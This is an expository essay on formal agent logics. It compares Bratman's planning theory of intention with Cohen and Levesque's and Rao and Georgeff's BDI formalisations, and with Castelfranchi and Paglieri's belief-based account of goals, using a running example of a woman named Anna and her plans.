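# Formalising goals and intentions in agent logics: should conceptual analysis come first?

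## Goals, intentions and what it means to formalise them

Agent logics are formal languages for describing what an agent, human or artificial, believes, wants and intends to do. Logicians and computer scientists have been writing them since the late 1980s. Some critics object that this work began before anyone understood goals and intentions well enough to define them exactly.

Anna would like to learn Italian, take up rowing and keep her evenings free, but she cannot do all three. In September she decides to take an Italian course. A week later she enrols in a Tuesday evening class and begins to wonder how she will get there from work by seven.

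Anna starts with desires, which conflict and which she could have for years without doing anything. Her goal, in the ordinary sense of a state of affairs that she aims at, is to be able to speak Italian. Her decision in September leaves her with an intention, meaning that she has settled on the course and will keep to it until she has the right kind of reason to stop. She is also forming a plan to carry out the intention (enrol, buy the textbook, leave work early on Tuesdays), with gaps that she will fill as the term approaches. Enrolling is an action, and perhaps the first sign to anyone else that she intended anything.

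Of these words, "goal" varies the most in meaning. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, define a goal as an internal representation, formed in advance, of a state of the world, with the potential and the function of steering behaviour towards that state. Anna's wish to row is already a goal by this definition, since they count desires as goals at an early stage of processing. Dignum and Sonenberg, in *A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS* (2004), distinguish desires from goals and ask how desires become goals. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems, groups of interacting agents, usually programs.) A claim about goals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

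### Bratman's planning theory

Most agent logics take their picture of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who was replying to Donald Davidson. In the 1960s Davidson held that to act with an intention is to act from a suitable desire and belief, without any separate state of intending. Someone raises an arm to signal a cab because she wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will get one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts, the difficulty is that people intend things before they do anything about them. Anna did so in the week before she enrolled. Davidson came to accept this, and in 1978 he proposed that such an intention is an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose even when they judge neither option better. If the Tuesday and Thursday classes suit Anna equally well, she can still settle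 on Tuesday. She then has an intention she lacked before, although her opinion of the two classes hasn't changed.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman started instead from intentions about the future and asked what part they play in people's reasoning. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives two reasons for having them. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it beforehand, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves.

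Bratman's example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. This problem arises from a demand for means-end coherence, which requires a plan to contain as much detail about means as the agent believes it needs by now. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing the merits of any options. This filtering arises from a demand for what Bratman calls strong consistency, which requires an agent's plans to fit together and to fit the agent's beliefs. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost for the two remaining options, a cab and a bus.

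None of this would work if people constantly reopened their intentions, so intentions also resist reconsideration, within limits. Someone who comes to believe that she cannot do what she intended has to think again. Bratman is more interested in less clear-cut cases. Suppose she has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds, on arriving, that the tickets cost more than she expected. She might choose the concert if she thought it through again. But doing so would take time and might upset her other arrangements, and these drawbacks may outweigh the gain. In that case it is reasonable for her to go in and watch the play, even though she would reasonably have chosen the concert had she started from scratch.

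People mostly rely on habit, rather than case-by-case deliberation, to settle whether to reconsider an intention. Bratman counts a failure to reconsider as reasonable when the habits behind it serve the person's desires well enough in the long run. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable so far, which Bratman thinks is misleading because it leaves out this stability. A mere desire plays a much smaller role than an intention. Anna's wish to row may tempt her on a Tuesday, but it need not lead her to look for a boathouse, and it does not rule out a course that meets at the same hour.

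Philosophers disagree about whether Bratman is right about what intentions are. Some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe deny that intending is a mental state at all, and hold that to intend an action is to be already under way with it. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Paglieri and Castelfranchi build intentions out of goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman treats intentions as basic. Other critics, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think the supposed demands for consistency and coherence are a myth, and that an agent has only her ordinary reasons for acting one way or another. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, adds to his own account. He holds that the practical benefits of planning do not fully explain why the demands bind in a particular case, and appeals to the agent's self-governance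 as well.

Bratman held that intentions control conduct, persist, and feed into further reasoning. Sinhababu accepts the task of explaining these features, and so do Paglieri and Castelfranchi. A logician who took up Bratman's 1987 theory therefore inherited a description of what intentions do that even some of its opponents accept, and a much more contested account of what intentions are.

### From "believes" to "true in every world"

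To formalise a notion is to state it in a language with exact rules, so that anyone can derive consequences from the statement and check them. Bratman did not do this. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) say in *BDI Logics* that one might call his theory semi-formal, because he isolates the concepts and relates them but gives no formal semantics, which would state exactly when a sentence about belief or intention is true. Phil Cohen and Hector Levesque, and at about the same time Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, supplied a formal semantics using a method that Jaakko Hintikka had set out in 1962 for knowledge and belief.

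The method relies on possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, though in practice it includes only the facts under discussion. If those facts are whether the Italian course still has a free place and whether it meets on Tuesdays, there are four possible worlds. Anna has read the timetable, so she believes that the course meets on Tuesdays, but she has heard nothing about places. Two worlds are compatible with her beliefs, one where the Tuesday course has a place and one where it doesn't. "The course meets on Tuesdays" is true in both, which on this approach is enough for her to believe it. "The course has a place" is true in only one, so she believes neither it nor its opposite.

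A modal operator is the notation for this. The word "not" also attaches to a sentence and makes a new one, but anyone who knows whether *p* is true knows whether "not *p*" is true. "Anna believes that *p*" is different, since she can believe falsehoods and miss truths, and to evaluate it one has to look at other worlds. Write B for "Anna believes that". The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives in the same form for knowledge, is then:

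B*p* is true in a world *w* if and only if *p* is true in every world compatible with what Anna believes in *w*.

Hintikka assumed that any attitude of this sort divides the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not. So the method also works for attitudes other than belief. For goals, we can take the worlds in which Anna gets what she aims at, and say that *p* is among her goals when *p* is true in all of them.

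What one gains is that general laws follow from the pattern of worlds. Suppose one requires that at least one world is always compatible with Anna's beliefs. Then she cannot believe both *p* and not-*p*, because no world makes both true. Some of the laws are unwelcome. If *p* is true in every world compatible with her beliefs, so is everything that follows logically from *p*, and the Anna of the logic believes all the consequences of her beliefs, which no real person does. (With goals and intentions there is the related side-effect problem, of stopping a logic from implying that agents intend every foreseen consequence of what they intend.)

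Writing formulas also means making choices that prose can leave open. Let I stand for "Anna intends that" and B for "Anna believes that". Bratman's demand for consistency forbids her to intend something while believing that it will not happen, which might be written I*p* → ¬B¬*p*, where the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Many philosophers hold something stronger, that whoever intends to do a thing believes that she will do it, or I*p* → B*p*. As long as Anna's beliefs are consistent, the stronger formula implies the weaker one, but the converse fails. Now suppose that she means to pass the exam in June and thinks her chances are about even. The weaker formula allows her to intend to pass, but under the stronger one she can at most intend to try. Critics of agent logics think that somebody should settle such questions first. Defenders can reply that comparing the two formulas is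 a good way to notice such questions.

### Three things called BDI, and two called ontology

BDI (belief, desire, intention) can refer to Bratman's theory of human planning, the family of logics with operators for these attitudes, or a family of computer programs. The programs are about as old as the logics. Georgeff and Lansky published their Procedural Reasoning System in 1987, and in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) sketched a design in which an agent's existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

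*BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) describes a loop common to such programs. The program takes in new events, updates its beliefs, picks a library plan that suits the event and its current beliefs, carries out one step of a plan it has adopted, and starts again. An intention in these programs is a stack of plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top.

"Intention" means a state of mind in the philosophy, a condition on possible worlds in the logics and a data structure in the programs, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to another. Engineers can build a reliable system around a stack of plans without settling whether Bratman is right about people. The meaning of "goal" varies too. De Silva and colleagues remark that goals in agent programming languages work more like the desires of BDI logics, since a separate part of the cycle decides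 what becomes of them. The claim that a program implements a logic also establishes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) points out that people use the phrase even where logical ideas only informed some of the development.

"Ontology" has a similar ambiguity, which Guarino (1998) tries to clear up in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*. For philosophers, an ontology is a system of categories that accounts for a certain vision of the world. It does not depend on a language, so Aristotle's is the same whether described in Greek or in English. For computer scientists, an ontology is something an engineer makes, consisting of a specific vocabulary and explicit assumptions about what the words mean, usually in the form of logical axioms. Two of these can differ merely because one uses English words and the other Italian, even if they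 share the same system of categories, which Guarino calls a "conceptualization".

The axioms capture that system only loosely. Guarino says they exclude some absurd interpretations without really giving the meaning of the vocabulary. An ontology of mental states might state that every intention belongs to an agent and has a goal. Bratman and presumably Sinhababu could both accept this and still disagree about what an intention is. Anyone who proposes to agree on an ontology of goals before formalising them needs to say which sense of "ontology" they mean, because a set of axioms is already a formalisation.

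### What "premature" can mean

A critic who calls this work premature may be making any of three complaints. One is that logicians formalised the concept before it was clear. Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007), in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, set out to "question and refine the conceptual foundations" of many theories of intentional action. They want an account of what an intention consists of and how it comes about. Their analysis is informal, but they mean it to have deep consequences for formal models.

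Another complaint is that the logics came before the evidence. In *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful* (2004), Edmonds argues that theory based mainly on intuition, which goes beyond its evidence, has a poor record and can do harm because theories influence what people look for. His example is Aristotle's anatomy, which was wrong and helped delay the spread of what dissection had revealed. His remedy is to observe, and to start with much less abstract models.

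The remaining complaint, which Edmonds also makes, is that the logics were developed before there was any use for them. He objects to papers that introduce a logic without drawing substantial inferences from it or applying it to anything, and compares them to papers that describe a simulation nobody has run.

One of these complaints can hold without the others. Even if philosophers agreed on exactly what an intention is, a logic of intention might still fit no actual person or program, and nobody might have a use for it. The designers of a delivery robot may find a list of goals in its software very useful without having any opinion about what goals are. The critics do not necessarily want the same changes, either. Edmonds does not want logic to serve as a language for philosophical discussion, and he is not asking for more conceptual analysis.

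Four positions have formed around all this:

- Settle what goals and intentions are before formalising them, because a logic built on a confused notion will keep the confusion.
- Treat a logic of goals and intentions as premature until somebody has tested it against real agents or obtained substantial results with it.
- Formalise early, because an exact model can alert its makers to gaps and hidden suppositions, as Dignum and Sonenberg argue.
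- Formalise only as much of a concept as a particular use requires, and leave the rest of it alone.

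## How two logics define goals and intentions

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define an intention as a goal that an agent gives up only for certain reasons. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic notion and write rules connecting it with beliefs and goals. Cohen and Levesque want their principles to serve as specifications for artificial agents and to approximate a theory of human action.

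Suppose Anna intends to catch the 6.10 train on Friday evening to visit her sister, but at 5.40 she learns that the railway has cancelled it. A logic of intention should give a sensible account of her intentions before and after the news.

### Intention as a kind of goal

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) restates the 1990 logic step by step. In that logic, a possible world is a single line of events that runs endlessly into the past and the future, so each world has only one future. If Anna doesn't know whether she will get away from work in time, this is because her beliefs are compatible with several worlds, and she gets away in time in only some of them.

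The definitions need a small vocabulary for time and action (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or"):

- HAPPENS *a*: the action *a* comes next.
- DONE *a*: the action *a* has just finished.
- ◇*p*: *p* is true now or at some later time.
- □*p*: *p* is true from now on.
- LATER *p*: *p* is false now and true at some later time, that is, ¬*p* ∧ ◇*p*.

BEL *p* follows Hintikka's rule for belief, and we call the worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs her belief worlds. Her beliefs must be consistent. If she believes *p*, she believes that she believes it, and if she doesn't believe *p*, she believes that she doesn't.

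GOAL *p* follows the same rule but uses her goal worlds, which we can think of as the futures she has chosen. There must always be at least one goal world, so nobody can have both *p* and ¬*p* as goals.

Cohen and Levesque add a condition they call realism, which requires every goal world to be a belief world as well, so Anna cannot choose a future that she has ruled out. Whatever is true in all her belief worlds is then also true in all her goal worlds, so BEL *p* → GOAL *p*. Oddly, this means that if Anna believes that it is raining, she has the goal that it is raining. She can also have the goal that the rain stops later, and the result is somewhat less odd if GOAL is read as "true in every future she has chosen" rather than "what she aims at". Meyer and colleagues rename the operator "preference" and remark that desire is rather neglected in the logic. They also report Sadek's weaker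 condition, which only requires the two sets of worlds to overlap. Under it, Anna cannot prefer the opposite of what she believes, but she need not prefer everything she believes.

GOAL is therefore too broad to capture aiming at something, and the next definition narrows it. An achievement goal is a goal that something should become true which the agent believes is not true yet:

A-GOAL *p* = GOAL (LATER *p*) ∧ BEL ¬*p*

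The rain is no longer a problem, since Anna believes that it is already raining, but other difficulties remain. In an objection recounted by Meyer and colleagues, Herzig and Longin imagine a general who believes that his message has not reached a colleague and that he will never find out whether it does. Under the formula, he can still have the achievement goal that the message arrives. Herzig and Longin would rather describe the goal as *believing* that the message has arrived, which is a goal he cannot have.

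Commitment enters with the persistent goal, which is an achievement goal with a restriction on dropping it:

P-GOAL *p* = GOAL (LATER *p*) ∧ BEL ¬*p* ∧ BEFORE (BEL *p* ∨ BEL □¬*p*, ¬GOAL (LATER *p*))

BEFORE (*r*, *s*) means that if *s* ever comes true, *r* comes true no later. In plain words, Anna has chosen that *p* will come true, believes that it hasn't yet, and will not stop choosing it until she believes either that it has come true or that it never will. Only her beliefs count, so she is still free to give up if the departure board is wrong and the train is running after all.

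An agent with a persistent goal to achieve two things together doesn't always have a persistent goal to achieve each one. Anna may be committed to having both a ticket and a seat reservation without being committed to having a ticket, because she believes she already has one and an achievement goal has to be something she believes false.

The BEFORE clause is also a statement about the future. Creel points out that an agent need not be aware that it holds, so she can be wrong about her own commitments. Later events can also determine whether she had an intention at all. Suppose that at noon Anna is set on catching the 6.10 train, and at three she loses interest on a whim. The clause was then false at noon, so by the definition she had no persistent goal. Since intentions are persistent goals, she had no intention either. Most people would say that she did intend to catch the train and then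 changed her mind.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call a commitment fanatical if the agent can give it up only on these two grounds. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, also want agents to adopt intentions against a background of other beliefs and goals, so there is a version with a reason *q* attached. In Levesque and colleagues' form of it, the agent keeps the goal until she believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false. If *q* is "I have the goal of seeing my sister", catching the train becomes a subgoal, and Anna can give it up once she no longer has the larger goal.

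Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who has forgotten his key and plans to climb the dormitory wall. Another student then opens the door. The first student hasn't climbed the wall and still could, but he no longer has a reason to. However, *q* can be anything, and if it is "I still feel like it", the goal hardly persists. Levesque and colleagues concede that it would be better to give agents changing priorities, so that they drop a goal when it conflicts with a more important one, but they do not include this in their logic.

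Intention can now be defined. An agent who intends an action has a persistent goal of having done it while believing that she was about to do it:

INTEND *a* = P-GOAL (DONE ([BEL (HAPPENS *a*)]? ; *a*))

The question mark turns the bracketed condition into a test, a step that takes no time and can occur only if the condition is true. The semicolon means "followed by". Anna is therefore committed to believing that she is about to board the 6.10 and then boarding it. If she boards the 6.10 believing that it is the 6.25 to somewhere else, she has not done what she intended. Levesque and colleagues call this kind of commitment a commitment to do the action deliberately. They require slightly more, that the agent believe throughout that she is doing the action, which would matter more for a six-hour drive than for stepping onto a train.

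People also intend results without knowing how they will bring them about. Anna might intend to be at her sister's by nine before she has looked at a timetable. For such cases there is a second definition:

INTEND *p* = P-GOAL ∃*e* DONE ([BEL ∃*e*′ HAPPENS (*e*′ ; *p*?) ∧ ¬GOAL ¬HAPPENS (*e* ; *p*?)]? ; *e* ; *p*?)

Here ∃*e* means "there is some course of action *e*", and the agent must be the one who carries it out. Anna is committed to having done something that gets her to her sister's. Just before doing it, she must believe that some course of action of hers will get her there, and the one she actually takes must succeed in at least one of her chosen futures. So she needs a plan by then, but some of its details can be wrong.

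Sadek and Bretier thought it too strict to require that the agent's own action bring about the result. For example, someone who intends a parcel to reach Rome hands it in at the post office and relies on other people to deliver it.

Meyer and colleagues use a shorter definition: Anna intends *p* if she has *p* as a persistent goal and believes that at some time an action of hers will make it true. They describe this as believing that she *can* achieve *p*, but their formula requires her to believe that she *will*. This reintroduces the disputed principle that anyone who intends something believes it will happen. Anna thinks she has an even chance of passing her June exam, so under the shorter definition she cannot intend to pass. Under the longer one she can, because the belief is part of what she is committed to rather than something she must already hold.

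### How much of Bratman follows

Cohen and Levesque say their formalism provides analyses of the three roles Bratman gave to intentions: intentions pose problems for further reasoning, they filter out conflicting options, and agents track whether their attempts to carry them out succeed.

The filter follows most cleanly from the logic. Suppose Anna believes that she cannot both catch the 6.10 and stay at work until seven. If she intended both, both would happen in each of her goal worlds. By realism, each goal world is also a belief world, and the two never both happen in her belief worlds. She has at least one goal world, so this is a contradiction, and she cannot intend both. The derivation uses only realism and the consistency of goals. It shows that Anna never has both intentions, which is part of what Bratman wanted. He also wanted the filter to save her from weighing the merits of staying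 late, but the logic cannot represent this saved effort.

Keeping track follows from the dropping condition. If Anna reaches the platform, pulls at a door and finds it stuck, she believes that she is not aboard, but she doesn't believe that she never will be. So she still has the goal, but that doesn't settle whether she tries the next door. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) derive the same roles for a revised version of the theory. They note that an agent who has failed must come to believe in a new attempt before she again intends, in their strong sense, to make one.

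The logic captures the role of posing problems least well. Anna's intention to be at her sister's by nine can succeed only if she first comes to believe that some action of hers will get her there, so in that sense it leaves her with something to work out. But no formula represents how she works it out. Meyer and colleagues single out the logic's lack of any account of how an intention becomes more detailed, as when Bratman's planner decides to go to Paris, then to go by train, then to take the seven o'clock train rather than the nine o'clock.

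Cohen and Levesque also need some assumptions about agents in general, which Creel lists. Agents know which simple actions they have just performed. If they believe that their action will produce some result, they believe that they will notice the result. They always have an opinion on whether they are about to perform a given simple action. No agent pursues an unachieved goal forever, or in symbols, ◇¬GOAL (LATER *p*).

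The theorem *From persistence to eventualities* follows from these. If Anna has a persistent goal that *p*, is right whenever she believes *p*, and won't come to believe *p* impossible before giving the goal up, then *p* eventually comes true. At some point she gives the goal up, because nobody keeps one forever. By then she must believe either that *p* is true or that it never will be, and the second is excluded by assumption. So she believes *p*, and since she is right whenever she believes it, *p* is true. The proof does not mention any action by Anna, and Munindar Singh's later criticism of the theory begins with this point.

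### Intention as a basic notion

Rao and Georgeff instead treat each possible world as a time tree, with one past and a branching future. At five o'clock on Friday, one branch of Anna's tree leads to the station, another to the coach stop, and another back to her desk. Branches can also differ in whether an action succeeds or fails, since a thief who fails to rob a bank leaves the world in a different state from one who never tried.

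This separates what Anna can choose from what she doesn't know. If she is unsure whether the railway has cancelled the train, she has two belief worlds, one a tree with a branch on which she boards it and the other a tree without such a branch. The branches within each tree are her options. Rao and Georgeff compare this to a decision tree, in which the arcs from a chance node correspond to different worlds and the arcs from a decision node to choices within one world.

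Two operators describe the branches. "Optional *r*" means that *r* is true on at least one path from the current moment, and "inevitable *r*" means that it is true on all of them. For example, it may be optional that John will eventually visit London and inevitable that the world will eventually end.

BEL, GOAL and INTEND all work in the same way, each with its own set of worlds. Anna intends *p* if and only if *p* is true in all her intention worlds. Rao and Georgeff don't define these worlds in terms of the other two sets, but they require every belief world to have a goal world as a sub-world (the same tree, possibly with some branches cut off), and every goal world to have an intention world as a sub-world. Anna starts from the options she believes she has, cuts away those she doesn't want, and then cuts away those she has decided against.

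Two axioms express this fit:

GOAL *r* → BEL *r*

INTEND *r* → GOAL *r*

The axioms apply only when *r* does not claim that something is inevitable. The important case is where *r* has the form "optional ◇*p*". The first axiom then means that if Anna has the goal that it be possible for her to catch the train, she believes that it is possible, but she needn't believe that she will catch it.

In Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic, the implication between goals and beliefs runs in the opposite direction from Cohen and Levesque's. Anna can believe that it is inevitably going to rain without having this as a goal, because some of her goal worlds may match none of her belief worlds, and it can stay dry in those. Rao and Georgeff use the same freedom so that an agent need not intend the side effects it foresees.

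Six more axioms complete the "basic system". An agent who intends a simple action now does it, though she may not succeed. If she intends something, she believes that she intends it, and she has the goal of intending it. If she has a goal, she believes that she has it. She notices whatever simple action has just taken place. And she eventually gives up every intention, whether or not she has fulfilled it.

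Meyer and colleagues find the axiom about acting rather strict, since an agent might reasonably put off what she intends. The axiom about giving up intentions has a worse problem. In this logic, as in most possible-worlds logics, agents intend every logical truth at every moment, so they can never give up intending that it either rains or doesn't. Taken literally, the axiom requires them to give this up. Rao and Georgeff suggest that one could restrict the axiom to actions for a different reason, that people may want to maintain some states indefinitely, but the restriction would also remove this conflict.

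None of this yet ties Anna's intentions at noon to her intentions at five. Rao and Georgeff leave that to a choice of commitment strategy, which they write as an additional axiom. In each case the agent intends that *p* will inevitably come about:

- A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until she believes *p*.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until she believes *p* or no longer believes that *p* is an option, in symbols BEL *p* ∨ ¬BEL (optional ◇*p*).
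- An open-minded agent keeps it until she believes *p* or no longer has the option of *p* as a goal, in symbols BEL *p* ∨ ¬GOAL (optional ◇*p*).

They also mention mixed cases, such as an agent who is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. They regard Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent as a single-minded agent whose beliefs are all true, and the agent whose commitment depends on a reason as an open-minded agent whose beliefs are all true.

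Putting commitment in a separate axiom changes how we describe the Anna who lost interest at three o'clock. At noon she did intend to catch the train, since that depends only on her intention worlds at noon. But she isn't an agent of any of these types, unless she had already given up the goal.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that she has achieved what she intended, because she keeps the intention until she believes this and cannot keep it forever. The same is true of a single-minded agent if she continues to believe that success is an option, and of an open-minded agent if she continues to have it as a goal. If their beliefs are true, all three agents also achieve what they intend.

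Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this establishes little. The proof never uses the axiom that agents act on their intentions, so the result is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally, and no agent can ensure that the extra conditions hold. They therefore add a theorem about a single-minded agent who does only what she intends and, after each action, still holds the beliefs she expected to hold. She too ends up believing that she has succeeded. Because she can work this out for herself, she also knows that success depends on her continuing to act as she intends. Rao and Georgeff take this to resolve Drew McDermott's puzzle, in which an agent concludes that his plan will work and drops it because the problem seems to be taken care of.

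### The cancelled train

In the 1990 logic, Anna has some belief worlds at noon in which she catches the 6.10 and others in which she doesn't. Her goal worlds are all belief worlds in which she knowingly boards it. At 5.40 she learns that the 6.10 is cancelled, and she no longer boards it in any of her belief worlds. Realism requires her goal worlds to be belief worlds, so she doesn't board it in any of those either, and she no longer has the goal. Realism therefore forces her to drop the goal at this point, while the definition of a persistent goal only permits her to.

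After the news, she can still intend to be at her sister's by nine, as long as she doesn't believe that getting there by then is impossible too. Neither logic has a rule that would then lead her to think of taking the coach.

In the 1991 logic, a single-minded Anna who hears the news no longer believes that catching the train is an option. She may therefore drop the intention, and the compatibility axioms again require her to. The same is true of an open-minded Anna, because she cannot have the goal without the belief.

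Under blind commitment, Anna keeps her intention to catch a train until she believes that she is aboard. The axioms also require anyone who intends to catch a train to believe that she has the option of catching it. So until Anna believes that she is aboard, she cannot come to believe that the railway has cancelled the train, even if she hears the cancellation announced. Rao and Georgeff call the strategy "clearly very strong", and combined with their other axioms, it limits what the agent can learn.

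Two variations distinguish the remaining cases. In one, Anna hears an unconfirmed rumour that the railway has cancelled the train. In the other, the train is running but her sister calls off the visit.

| Type of commitment | News of the cancellation | Unconfirmed rumour | Sister calls off the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal, no reason attached | Drops the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
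| Persistent goal, relative to the visit | Drops it | Keeps it | May drop it |
| Blind | Cannot believe the news | Cannot take the rumour seriously | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it if she gives up the goal |

The rumour is the most revealing of these cases. In the 1990 logic, Anna keeps her intention because one belief world in which she catches the train is enough. In the 1991 logic, believing that the train is an option means that every belief world has a branch on which she catches it, and the rumour has given her a belief world without one. So she has to drop the intention because of a mere doubt. Bratman's demand for consistency would not require this, since Anna doesn't yet believe that she won't catch the train.

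Single-minded and fanatical agents handle the sister's phone call badly, because they take the train anyway. It seems that an agent who is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means would give up on the visit and still catch the 6.10 train.

### What Bratman had left open

Bratman denied that intentions are made of beliefs and ordinary desires, and Meyer and colleagues call it a "surprising move" for Cohen and Levesque to define them in terms of belief and goals. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the GOAL operator already stands for something chosen and consistent, rather than an ordinary desire. Bratman's list of the roles that intentions play does not settle whether they are reducible, since a defined operator could play those roles as well as a basic one. Creel defends the definition because every additional basic operator complicates the logic.

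Rao and Georgeff's extra operator has another drawback. They describe intention worlds as those that the agent "has committed to attempt to realize". This is enough for deriving what follows from being committed, but it doesn't explain what commitment is.

Bratman's account of planning doesn't require time to be a line or a tree. He writes about options, such as taking a cab or a bus to the airport, and a tree shows these directly. With lines, an option Anna won't take can appear only as a different world. Creel considers neither clearly better for specifying agents. Lines are simpler, and trees suit processes that could go more than one way. But the choice affects what the other operators mean. Meyer and colleagues trace the opposite axioms about belief and goals partly to this choice, and warn that the two logics seem to have different notions of a goal. A philosopher asking which axiom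 is true of goals would first have to say which picture of time she meant.

Both logics also require goals to be consistent. Rao and Georgeff explain that desires can conflict, and that by "goals" they mean chosen desires that are consistent with each other. Meyer and colleagues note, however, that a later paper relabelled the same operator "desire". Bratman required plans and intentions to be consistent. Because the two logics extend this requirement to goals, they have no operator for conflicting desires like Anna's when she wanted to learn Italian, take up rowing and keep her evenings free.

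In Bratman's theory, consistency is also a standard that an agent can fail to meet. A person who plans to be in two places on Friday evening, knowing that she can't be, is making a mistake that others can point out to her. Neither logic can describe her, because both require an agent's goals to be consistent in every model.

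## The case for settling what goals are before formalising them

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri, two cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council, think that BDI logics started from the wrong list of mental states. In *For a science of layered mechanisms*, Castelfranchi (2014) calls motivation the weakest part of psychology. In his view, researchers know in detail how people acquire and organise knowledge, but very little about how a goal arises, competes with other goals and leads to action. If he is right, the logicians of the late 1980s could borrow a well-developed account of belief but no comparable account of goals.

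His own attempt to fill the gap goes back at least to *Reasons* (1996). This exploratory paper looks for "basic ontological categories" but offers no complete or formal account of them. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's 2007 theory is also informal.

### What counts as a goal

Paglieri and Castelfranchi treat a goal as a representation that can steer behaviour towards what it represents. They take this idea from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. An important influence was a loop that the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960. In this loop, the system compares how things are with how they should be and looks for an action that will reduce any mismatch. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, recalls the psychologists' example of hammering a nail, where the goal is a mental image of the nail driven into the wall.

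The definition excludes several things that look like goals. The temperature set on a thermostat's dial is a goal, but saving fuel is not, even if the heating system was designed to do so, because the system never compares its fuel use with a target. People eat because they are hungry, and very few have the goal of taking in protein, although that is part of what eating is for. A driver who brakes out of habit expects the car to slow down, but this expectation is not a goal, because the situation on the road, not the expectation, triggers the braking.

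A possible-worlds logic makes none of these distinctions. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, for example, a goal is whatever is true in every world the agent has chosen, whether or not anything in the agent represents it.

In another respect, the definition is broad, since it allows an agent to have a goal without pursuing it, or without being able to pursue it. For example, Anna can have the goal that Saturday will be sunny, though she can only hope for it.

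Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008), in *More than control freaks*, criticise the philosopher Susan Hurley for describing goals only as part of a mechanism that controls action, when people also use goals to evaluate things and to motivate themselves. Their own definition of a goal mentions only the steering of behaviour, so it may need widening too.

### From a wish to an action

Paglieri and Castelfranchi hold that an agent cannot activate, keep, prefer or pursue a goal without suitable beliefs, some of which may be implicit. They sort these beliefs by the stage at which they matter. Anna's wish to row, which she put aside when she decided to learn Italian, illustrates this.

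In April, Anna sees crews training on the river and wants to row again. Her belief that crews are on the water is a triggering belief, which activates the goal through an association she already had. Paglieri and Castelfranchi equate an active goal like this with a desire. Other goals have a condition built into them. If Anna had always wanted to row should a club ever open nearby, the news that one had opened would activate that goal.

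**Evaluation.** Anna's goal does not become pursuable if she believes that she can already row, that the goal will be achieved without her doing anything, or that it is impossible. She believes none of these things, so the goal becomes pursuable.

In the deliberation stage, Anna considers the fee and the large amount of free time that rowing would take. She also notices some conflicts. The beginners' course meets on Tuesday evenings, when she has her Italian class, so she doesn't have time for both. Rowing also conflicts with her wish to keep her evenings free. If she wanted to row only to get fit, and already planned to swim for the same reason, one of the two would be superfluous. To settle the conflicts, she needs beliefs about how much each goal is worth to her and how urgent it is. The club is running its last beginners' course, and she can take Italian again in the autumn, so she picks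 rowing, which becomes a chosen goal.

**Checking.** The club accepts only people who can swim fifty metres. If Anna believes that she can't, or that the river is in flood, she has to postpone the goal. She must also believe that the course is a way of learning to row. Once her beliefs meet these conditions, she has an executive goal and can act on it.

Afterwards the agent sees how things went, revises her beliefs and works out what was wrong with the plan. Beliefs support the goal throughout. In Castelfranchi's account, when one of these beliefs changes, the goal may go into a "waiting room", or the agent may abandon it. He concludes that changing what people do requires changing their goals, which in turn requires changing their beliefs.

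Paglieri and Castelfranchi also give short definitions of the later kinds of goal, which look almost like logic:

- A *pursuable* goal is an active goal about which the agent has no assessment belief, meaning no belief that it is already achieved, will achieve itself or is impossible.
- A *chosen* goal is a pursuable goal that the agent does not believe too costly. In addition, either she believes that it conflicts with no other goal, or she prefers no other goal to it.
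- An *executive* goal is a chosen goal for which the agent does not believe that she lacks the ability or the right conditions.

They abbreviate "pursuable goal" to P-GOAL, which has nothing to do with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal.

### Atoms and molecules

Anna's chosen goal of being able to row is not yet an intention. She also has to choose something to do about it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi write this as a definition, in which FDI stands for a future-directed intention, C-GOAL for a chosen goal and *A* for an action:

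FDI(*p*) if and only if C-GOAL(*p*) and C-GOAL(*A*) and Bel(*A* is a means to *p*)

So Anna intends to be able to row if she has chosen that outcome, has chosen to take the course, and believes that the course will teach her to row. On the evening of the first session, taking the course becomes an executive goal, and she has a present-directed intention.

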